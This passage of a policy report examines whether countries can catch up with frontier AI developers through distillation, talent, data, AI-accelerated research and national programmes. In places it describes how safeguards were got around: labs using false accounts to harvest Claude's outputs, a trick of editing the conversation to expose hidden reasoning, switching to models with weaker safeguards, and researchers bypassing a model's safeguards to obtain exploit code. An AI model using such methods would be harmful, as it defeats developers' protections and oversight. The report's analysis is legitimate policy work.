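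The three companies wanted somewhat different things from Claude. DeepSeek asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and draft replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot concentrated on coding, computer use and images, and MiniMax on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

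None of the three had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* went to press. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month, in a letter to a congressional committee that Defense One (2026) quoted. In June Anthropic added Alibaba. CyberScoop gives the figures in that complaint as 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts over six weeks. Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese developers and gave much higher numbers:

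| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | up to February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | up to February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | up to February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
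| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

Not all of these exchanges were training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, while saving at least some of the exchanges for training. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research, such as improving its training software.

Lambert suggests about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 billion tokens. That is less than half of what R1's student models trained on, so the exchanges could explain only a small part of DeepSeek's progress. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to 130 billion tokens, which could matter a lot. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, those would cost about $2 million, around 1% of the price of renting compute for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

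Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports export controls, which it argues distillation undermines. Outsiders also can't inspect its logs. But it described specific evidence, including account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. Large-scale copying therefore very likely took place.

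China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge on July 27, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It called the accusations baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but didn't name any. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese company SenseTime, had already argued that distillation is standard practice, in Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Anthropic agrees that it is standard practice for companies to distil their own models, as American companies routinely do, but objects to distilling someone else's through false accounts.

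### How much distillation explains

The strongest official claim comes from the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026), published in September, which describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' strategy rather than just a supplement. But some dates in its public evidence conflict. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and both American models came out in the second half of that year. The US agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates still wouldn't fit the period they give.

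The agencies also say that Moonshot used large amounts of Claude Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report, published the same month, describes Moonshot using mostly Opus models, and the only attempt to copy Fable that it describes is Z.ai's. The agencies may have evidence that neither they nor Anthropic published.

The argument over Kimi K3 started in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. A Moonshot employee joked in reply that the company must have set a world record, since Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Anthropic had first released Fable 5 in June, about five weeks before K3, although the US government blocked foreign access for part of that time. Five weeks is far too short to build a frontier model from scratch, which counts against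 the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable, but it is probably long enough to collect Fable's answers and use them to improve K3 in the last stage of training.

Independent researchers complained that the US claims of IP theft lacked evidence and pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By September 30, OpenAI had concluded that Moonshot had used them (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

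K3's weakness at hacking is indirect evidence that it learned from Claude's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a test by the British and American government AI institutes in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and K3 averaged 32.2%. The American models took full control of the target in 20 cases, and K3 in none. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Claude's answers would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. That would explain why K3 is near the frontier in general but not in hacking. But Moonshot may not have trained K3 much for hacking, and followers also trail on most long, unfamiliar tasks.

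The theory is harder to apply to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. According to Ruberry, Anthropic said in September that the model rivalled Mythos in hacking. Yet Anthropic had not seen anyone distil Mythos, and its safeguards had made Z.ai give up on Fable. Z.ai did turn to another American company's model for help with hacking problems, so distillation may have played a part. But Z.ai probably also needed a good deal of its own work to match Mythos.

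ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a rough comparison because its founder reportedly banned staff from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower, according to Stan (2026), *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. Epoch AI guesses that one of ByteDance's main models got unusually little out of its computing power, which is consistent with the ban slowing its progress. But Epoch AI makes the same guess about xAI's Grok 3 and 4, so ByteDance's result may have other causes.

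After the first accusations, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a legal analysis that supports sanctions, concluded that the public record didn't show how central distillation was to any one company. The September documents prove that distillation took place on a much larger scale, but they still don't show how central it was. To judge that, an outsider would need to see the same model trained with and without the copied answers.

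Ho's guess allows a rough estimate. If distillation turns a tenfold disadvantage in computing power into a threefold one, and so a nine-month lag into a four-month one, blocking it completely would set Chinese developers back by about five months. They would still have capable models, and no developer outside China would reach the frontier as a result.

### Defences and sanctions

The leaders have made copying harder. Anthropic looks for accounts that behave alike, shares warning signs with other companies, and asks suspicious customers to prove their identity. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the original, which makes stolen transcripts less useful. Fable 5.1 also stops new API customers from editing the conversation before its reasoning, a common trick for exposing that reasoning. The three US agencies recommend going further by subtly altering the answers given to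 suspected copiers, but an honest customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers.

These defences are only as strong as those of the least protected good model, because copiers can switch to it. When Fable's safeguards spoiled Z.ai's attempt to learn hacking from it, Z.ai's staff switched to an older Claude model and another company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. The companies could coordinate more closely, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about competition law has limited what they share.

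In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to name companies that extract American models' capabilities and consider restricting exports to them. The bill would also allow the president to freeze their assets. The next day, the White House promised in a memorandum to share information with American developers and explore ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. But it also said in the memorandum that the copies fall short of the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

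Another bill would have the federal standards agency help companies defend themselves against distillation attacks, Johnson (2026) reported in October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. By mid-October the government had not restricted exports to any Chinese developer over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

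American companies disagree about how tightly to restrict distillation. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter in July that defended distillation as an essential technique and asked for narrow rules against unlawful copying. Nvidia sells chips to the followers, and Meta used distillation for a model it released in August.

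A government elsewhere has to weigh the legal risk against the saving. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models, and a national programme would find it harder than a private company to conceal its identity with false accounts. The programme could lawfully train on the outputs of an open-weight model if the licence allows, but that model would be months behind the frontier.

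### Researchers

Hiring someone who has done the work is the surest way to get knowledge that nobody has written down, as Samsung found with memory chips. In AI, researchers who change jobs take knowledge both to latecomers and to leaders. Epoch AI notes that some have left OpenAI for France's Mistral, but many more have left universities for the companies with the most computing power.

Pay is one reason. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for lower Chinese prices, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Ho thinks this helps explain why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been working in the United States in 2019 were still there.

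China can absorb these losses because it trains so many researchers. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 people who had written DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of them had returned to China. Senior researchers have returned too. In 2025, Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. A country that trains a few dozen such researchers a year has no comparable reserve, so losing five could end a project.

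The central group can be small, however. DeepSeek's paper on R1 listed 18 core contributors among about 200 authors. They relied on many colleagues who prepared data and kept the chips running, but most rich countries could afford to hire 200 people. Paying them an average of $1 million a year each would cost a government $200 million a year, about as much as one final training run and a fraction of the computing budget for research.

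Giving researchers a reason to come is harder. They want chips for their experiments and colleagues they can learn from, and the leaders offer both. Money alone has had mixed results even in the United States. Meta offered some researchers packages reportedly worth over $100 million in 2025, but still had no model in the leading group at the end of 2026. Having experts in the country also doesn't mean that the government can use them. Britain has one of the world's largest concentrations of frontier researchers, but many of them work for Google DeepMind, whose parent company is American.

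### Data

Developers of popular AI products get data from their users that nobody else has. It shows them what people want a model to do and where it fails. In programming, it also shows whether an answer worked, because users either keep the code or discard it. A new national model has almost no users to supply this data, while OpenAI has around a billion.

Several Chinese companies have found ways around this. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi may have offered a model free to attract foreign programmers, whose sessions it then fed through Claude to produce training data. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to record what customers did with them. These conversations contained names, email addresses and company secrets, and most of the users hadn't agreed to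 this, so a democratic government could hardly do the same.

But a government is a large employer. If 500,000 public servants each put five questions to a national model on 220 working days, they would produce 550 million exchanges a year, more than three times the number Anthropic counted from Alibaba between May and July. The state would have to protect personal information, and staff would need a good reason to choose the national model over a better foreign one. Their questions would mainly show what office workers need, so they would help make the model useful in government but do much less for its mathematics or science.

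Reinforcement-learning environments are easier to buy. An environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a way to score the result. For example, a model might have to find an error in a copy of a company's accounts, and a program would check whether it found the right one. Specialist companies build environments for the leading developers. In 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

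A follower with money can order training environments. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. A state without users could therefore buy much of the practice material its model needs. But the leader can buy the same tasks and has more chips to run them on, so this doesn't favour the follower.

A state may already own data in its local language. English makes up more than 40% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, while Korean makes up less than 1%. A national library, broadcaster or court system can add material that foreign developers don't have. This should help a model write naturally and get local law and history right. It will do little for programming or science, where much of the best material is in English and a correct answer is the same everywhere.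 For a small language that foreign companies neglect, local data may still be the best reason to train a model.

Records from industry are probably more valuable. Chipmakers, shipyards and hospitals have years of measurements that never reached the internet, including records of failed attempts. Such records capture some of the practical experience that made jet engines so hard to copy. Because the leaders can't get them from the web or from another model, a state could trade access to them for computing power or guaranteed use of a frontier model. It could also use them to adapt an existing model, as Cursor did with code, and get a useful specialist system without training its own frontier model.

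## Whether new methods or AI-run research could change the order

Copying can bring a follower close to the leaders but not past them. Samsung and China's electric-car makers got ahead when the technology changed and the leaders' experience lost some of its value. AI methods have changed twice since 2024, first with reasoning models and then with coding agents. American companies moved first both times, and Chinese developers followed within months. The ranking of companies changed a good deal, but no latecomer state took the lead.

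### Reasoning models

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by making pretraining bigger. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The model could try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI published the results but not the training method, and it hid the full reasoning from customers.

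DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online ten weeks later. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, with the weights and a paper explaining the method. The central step was simple. DeepSeek gave its existing base model, V3, problems with checkable answers and rewarded the right ones. The model's score on AIME, the mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70% without any worked examples of reasoning. The finished R1, which was trained with some examples, scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for OpenAI's December version of o1. On the science questions in GPQA, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

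DeepSeek may also have done this with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and guesses ten times as much for o1. The o1 figure could be far off, because Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for the later training.

DeepSeek followed OpenAI very quickly but did not overtake it. OpenAI had announced a stronger reasoning model, o3, a month before R1 came out. On a broader set of reasoning tests run by SemiAnalysis, R1 started 12.1 points behind o1. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. By then o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were further ahead.

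### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it read files, run commands, see the errors and try again. Cognition, an American start-up, showed an early one in March 2024. SemiAnalysis credits Anthropic with first making the combination work well, in Claude Code, which became generally available in May 2025. Anthropic had concentrated on programming rather than competing for the top scores in reasoning. By August 2026 it had added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

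SemiAnalysis dates the start of the agent era to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On its set of agent tests, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. SemiAnalysis also acknowledged that Kimi K3 might outscore Claude Fable 5, which would be the closest a Chinese model has come to taking the lead so far. But its staff still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had the better harness and partly because test scores are an imperfect guide to real work.

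### Gaps that open and close

SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a leading company finds a new method and jumps ahead, others work out what it did and catch up, and the next new method opens another gap. In the first of the three eras it identifies, the early years of scaling up, Meta's Llama 2 started 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models closed that gap in July 2024, seven weeks before o1-preview opened a new one.

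SemiAnalysis estimates that the time needed to catch up has roughly halved with each era. This is limited encouragement for latecomers, because the trend rests on only three eras and the last drop, from 8.5 months to between 4.8 and 6, was less than a halving. "Catching up" also means matching the leader's first model of the era, and leaders now release new models much more often, every 51 days on average in the era of agents compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. The leaders therefore released about two models in the time followers took to match o1-preview, and about three in the time they took to match Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

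In Brezis and colleagues' model of leapfrogging, the leader loses its place only if experience with the old method helps little with the new one. In AI, that experience has helped a great deal. Reinforcement learning for reasoning needs a strong pretrained model to start from, and DeepSeek could make R1 because V3 had almost matched GPT-4o in December 2024. Coding agents in turn depend on reasoning and on the same kind of reinforcement learning.

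The leaders' chips and staff were useful for the new methods too. OpenAI's researchers had published work in 2023 on rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and the company had hired Noam Brown, known for poker programs that plan ahead. The new methods also made large data centres more valuable, because models now needed computing power to practise and to reason. A leader whose chips and staff remain useful has no reason to delay switching to a new method.

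The changes did reorder companies. Anthropic moved ahead of OpenAI, Meta lost its place among the best open-weight developers after a disappointing Llama 4, and in China Moonshot overtook DeepSeek. New methods seem to create openings, but so far companies in the two leading countries have taken them, much as Pérez's example of Silicon Valley would suggest.

### Candidates for the next break

A new method would help latecomers catch up only if it made the leaders' models, chips or staff less useful. None of the current candidates clearly does this.

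Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for years, argues that models trained to predict text will never understand the physical world properly. He left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs in Paris to develop a new architecture, "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will develop. If he is right, some of the leaders' experience with text will lose its value. But the same chips can train world models, and Google DeepMind already builds them.

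Chinese developers have tried more modest changes. A standard transformer's attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones. In some of their models, Moonshot and Alibaba have replaced most of these layers with versions that use less computing power on long texts. But both companies have published designs, so the leaders can use them too.

Robotics looks more promising for latecomers. China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, and Japan, South Korea and Germany have large robot industries of their own. Records of how machines grip, slip and break are not on the internet, so a company that trains on web text has no head start in this data. However, developers often build robot-control models on top of models trained on images and language, so the leaders' experience still helps them. A country could also lead in robots and buy the general-purpose model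 inside them from someone else.

Distributed training would let several countries combine data centres that are far apart. Chips in a training run normally exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets each site work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with machines on three continents. The training run took roughly 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about 1,700 times fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>. Better versions would make combining sites easier, but they wouldn't give anyone more chips, and a leader with several large sites would benefit too.

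A new kind of chip could weaken Nvidia without helping a latecomer. Britain's Graphcore designed an unusual AI processor but couldn't win enough customers from Nvidia, and Japan's SoftBank bought it in 2024. Huawei combines weaker chips into large systems, which helps China cope with a shortage but doesn't make the leaders' chips obsolete.

A state that waits for a better chance to catch up is relying on a discovery that nobody can schedule, and it would need a capable team already in place to use that discovery.

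### AI that speeds up AI research

The leaders have started using their models to develop the next ones, which could put them further ahead even if chip ownership doesn't change.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that progress has about doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident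 that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could accelerate other developers. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration shows clearly only when Anthropic's unreleased models are counted, and followers can't use those.

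Doubling the speed of progress takes far more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula to show why:

research effort = √(labour × experiment compute)

AI progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. With experiment compute unchanged, the rate at which methods improve grows with the square root of research labour, so this takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten times, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

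Under the same formula, a follower with as much labour as the leader but a tenth of the experiment compute can manage about 32% of the leader's research effort. If AI does most of the labour, the follower needs chips for that as well. With a tenth of both the labour and the experiment compute, it manages 10%.

In October, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's own *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such figures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

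Programming is only part of research, and two experiments tested the rest. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. Each model directed a fixed coding agent on eight open-ended research problems, so that the model's programming skill wouldn't affect the result. Sherburn compared 20 models with the best attempts by 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, reaching the same score with less than half the experiment compute. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have improved no faster than before.

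The other experiment gave a much less impressive result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. With the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The AI agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in chip time, but the best achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain. This was a single comparison, so the models might do better on another problem.

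The two results are compatible, because a model can be good at choosing experiments on a given problem and still be poor at finding an original solution. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, AI mostly speeds up work that uses known methods, which favours companies that already have the best models and the most chips. An AI that could invent new methods might eventually help a latecomer leapfrog the leaders, but the leaders would probably have it first.

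Whether the speed-up will keep growing is uncertain. Better models do more research, which produces better models, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could eventually slow the cycle. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of this view but not a later bottleneck. Such a bottleneck would still leave the companies with the most chips ahead.

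### What a faster leader does to the lag

Suppose that a follower is four months behind. The leader's progress then doubles in speed for a year, while the follower's stays the same.

Suppose we measure capability in months of progress at the old pace, with the leader starting at 0 and the follower at −4. In twelve months the leader gains 24 and the follower 12, which puts them at 24 and 8. The leader passed 8 after four months, so the backward-looking lag, which is the one release dates show, has doubled from four months to eight. The follower needs another 16 months at its old pace to reach the leader's present level, so the forward-looking lag has quadrupled.

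The result depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. At METR's lower figure of 1.3 times, the lags would be 5.8 and 7.6 months. At three times, they would be 9.3 and 28 months.

They would also be much smaller if the follower sped up too. Copying the leader's methods or distilling its models might make the follower 50 percent faster. The follower could also use its own models for research once they were good enough, or rent the leader's.

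| What the follower does | Backward-looking lag after a year | Forward-looking lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old pace | 8 months | 16 months |
| Copies enough to go 1.5 times as fast | 5 months | 6.7 months |
| Doubles its speed after four months, using its own models | 4 months | 4 months |
| Doubles its speed at once, using the leader's model | 2 months | 2 months |

In the third case, the follower repeats everything the leader did, but four months later. Its lag therefore stays at four months, although the gap in ability doubles. This case also assumes the follower has enough chips to run its AI researchers on the same scale as the leader does.

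The first case doesn't seem to have happened to China, whose lag on the ECI was, if anything, shorter in July 2026 than the average up to the end of 2025. Chinese developers have probably sped up too, by copying and by using coding agents, though the leaders may have made more progress with unreleased models.

For a country starting from nothing, access to the leaders' agents matters more than the price of using them. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices. At that rate, a national team of 200 people working 220 days a year would pay about $106 million annually, much less than it would spend on computing power for training and experiments.

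But the supplier or its government can withdraw access, as Washington did for a time in June. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told the interviewer Tom Reed that month that a new project outside the United States would probably need American coding agents at the start. Without them, even researchers hired from the leading companies would work much more slowly, and the project would fall further behind while they built a replacement. Leicht suggests negotiating access for the opening phase and using it to build the project's own agent as quickly as possible.

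## What national and pooled model programmes have achieved

Several governments were already paying for national language models in June 2026, when the US government showed that it could withdraw American ones overnight. The results so far are modest. The best model from outside the United States and China is South Korean, and well behind the best Chinese ones. But no middle power has spent anything close to a leading developer's budget, so the results show only what small programmes can do.

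### The June cut-off

On June 9, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners who would use it to find and repair software flaws. The US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them.

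Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either version, including Anthropic's employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official gave a wider reason for the order, saying that Anthropic had refused to pause the release and that the government wanted the model locked down until its security agencies had strengthened their defences.

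Anthropic disputed the danger, writing in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models had found the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model outside the US government's control. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time.

American users got their access back first. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of US companies and federal agencies, more than 100 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, according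 to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

OpenAI's case was milder. In late June it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Winter-Levy and colleagues write that Washington barred a public release, whereas OpenAI says it chose to follow a request. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

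The interruption lasted just under three weeks and affected only the newest models. Claude Opus 4.8, which was better than anything a middle power had built, kept working for foreign users throughout. The June interruption is therefore weak evidence that a country could suddenly lose all its American AI, but good evidence that it could lose the best of it without warning. The order also made no exception for Singapore or Qatar, even though their state investment funds held shares in Anthropic.

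Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". In July, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced that the country would train its existing models on security data to produce its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*).

### Korea's contest

South Korea had started on a general model a year earlier. In June 2025 the government launched a contest to develop one with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It chose five teams, gave them access to Nvidia chips and planned to eliminate teams until two were left. In January 2026 it dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud, whose model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The start-up Motif Technologies later took a vacant place.

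In August the ministry judged the four remaining teams. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' assessments for 35 and users' opinions for 25. Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, higher than any other model from outside the United States and China. Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the ministry still eliminated Motif because experts and users found its model less practical. The teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage went through.

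That decision is defensible if the aim is a model that Korean companies will use. It is harder to reconcile with a target defined by frontier performance, because it removed the team that scored highest on that measure.

In November Eom Yeol, the ministry's head of AI policy, compared each country's best models on the same index. He gave Korea 47, the United States 63 and China 60, according to *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"* (안, 2026). Korea's score was about 75% of the American one. Reaching 95% would take 60 points, the score he gave China. These percentages are only a rough guide, and the scores seem to predate the index's October revision, after which China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

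Still, the Korean teams got this far with little computing power. The government supplied each team with around 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and promised about 1,000 for the second half. Third place in the world is a creditable result with so few chips, even if the gap to second is large.

### Korea's second attempt

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April persuaded the ministry that the contest was too small. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible, said in October that teams with 1,000 chips each couldn't keep up with frontier models. The companies and experts he consulted had advised concentrating resources instead of dividing them. He said it was unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the American companies, and aimed for a model close to China's best open ones (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

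South Korea planned to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in a frontier AI project from 2027, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). On December 2 parliament passed a budget with 4.6 trillion won for the project, out of 9.4 trillion for AI as a whole (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*).

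The chip budget works out to about $290,000 per chip, roughly seven times the price of a B300. Presumably it either also covers servers, networking, buildings and electricity, or pays for more than 10,000 chips. A cluster of that size could train one model on the scale of the leading developers' recent models within months, but would leave little computing capacity for experiments.

Private investors are supposed to add more. At a parliamentary hearing on October 23, an opposition lawmaker put the total at 16 trillion won, 5 trillion of it public, and worried that the government would press companies to contribute. Bae told the hearing that he had first planned to give the project to the contest's two winners. He changed the plan because giving the same firms ten times as many chips would look like favouritism, according to *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026). The government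 will now buy shares instead of giving grants, so that taxpayers get part of any profit. It had not yet decided whether to set up a new company.

Sixteen trillion won is about $11.8 billion. Anthropic spends that much on computing and infrastructure in less than four months, so Ryu was right to rule out matching the Americans. The Chinese target looks more affordable. Z.ai, whose models were later only months behind the frontier, spent $216 million on research computing in one year, one-thirteenth of Korea's public chip budget. But Z.ai had an experienced team, and it also trained on Claude's outputs in ways that a government could hardly copy.

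Time may be a bigger problem than money. The ministry planned to choose the company or companies in February 2027 and start work in March, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). The project would be moving quickly if it matched today's best Chinese open model by December 2027. But if the leaders' time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, their models could by then handle tasks about ten times as long as today's. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, made the same point in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), saying, "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different." Choi wants the government to say what the new model is for and how long it should take.

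The older contest continues alongside the new frontier project, but its purpose has changed. Its two winners will be able to join the frontier project or focus on models for particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that both efforts can last, because companies and ministries would probably choose the frontier model if it succeeded.

### Other national programmes

Motif's score of 47 was the highest from outside the two leading countries in August, ahead of every other national programme. The programmes' budgets and methods vary greatly.

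| Programme | Money | Computing power | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (Mistral, a private company) | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 | 3,000 H200 chips to train its December 2025 flagship | Mistral Large 3 |
| European Union | €20 billion plan for up to five "gigafactories", announced in February 2025 | About 100,000 chips planned for each | EuroLLM, a small multilingual model |
| United Arab Emirates | State and private funds | Permission in November 2025 for up to 35,000 chips; a one-gigawatt site under construction | Falcon, K2 |
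| Saudi Arabia (Humain, a state-owned company) | State investment fund | Permission in November 2025 for up to 35,000 chips | ALLaM, for Arabic |
| Japan | About ¥1 trillion over five years, planned in December 2025 | To come from the new programme | SoftBank's Sarashina, Preferred Networks' PLaMo |
| India | 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, approved in March 2024 | More than 38,000 chips for subsidised rent | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model |

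Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, has come closest to rivalling the American companies commercially. Most of the 2025 investment in Mistral came from ASML, the Dutch company that gives Europe its strongest position in the chip supply chain. But Mistral trained Large 3 on an older type of chip than Korea now plans to buy, and on fewer than a third as many. The EU's gigafactories would be much larger. They are shared facilities, though, and the EU has no single developer that could use one for months at a time.

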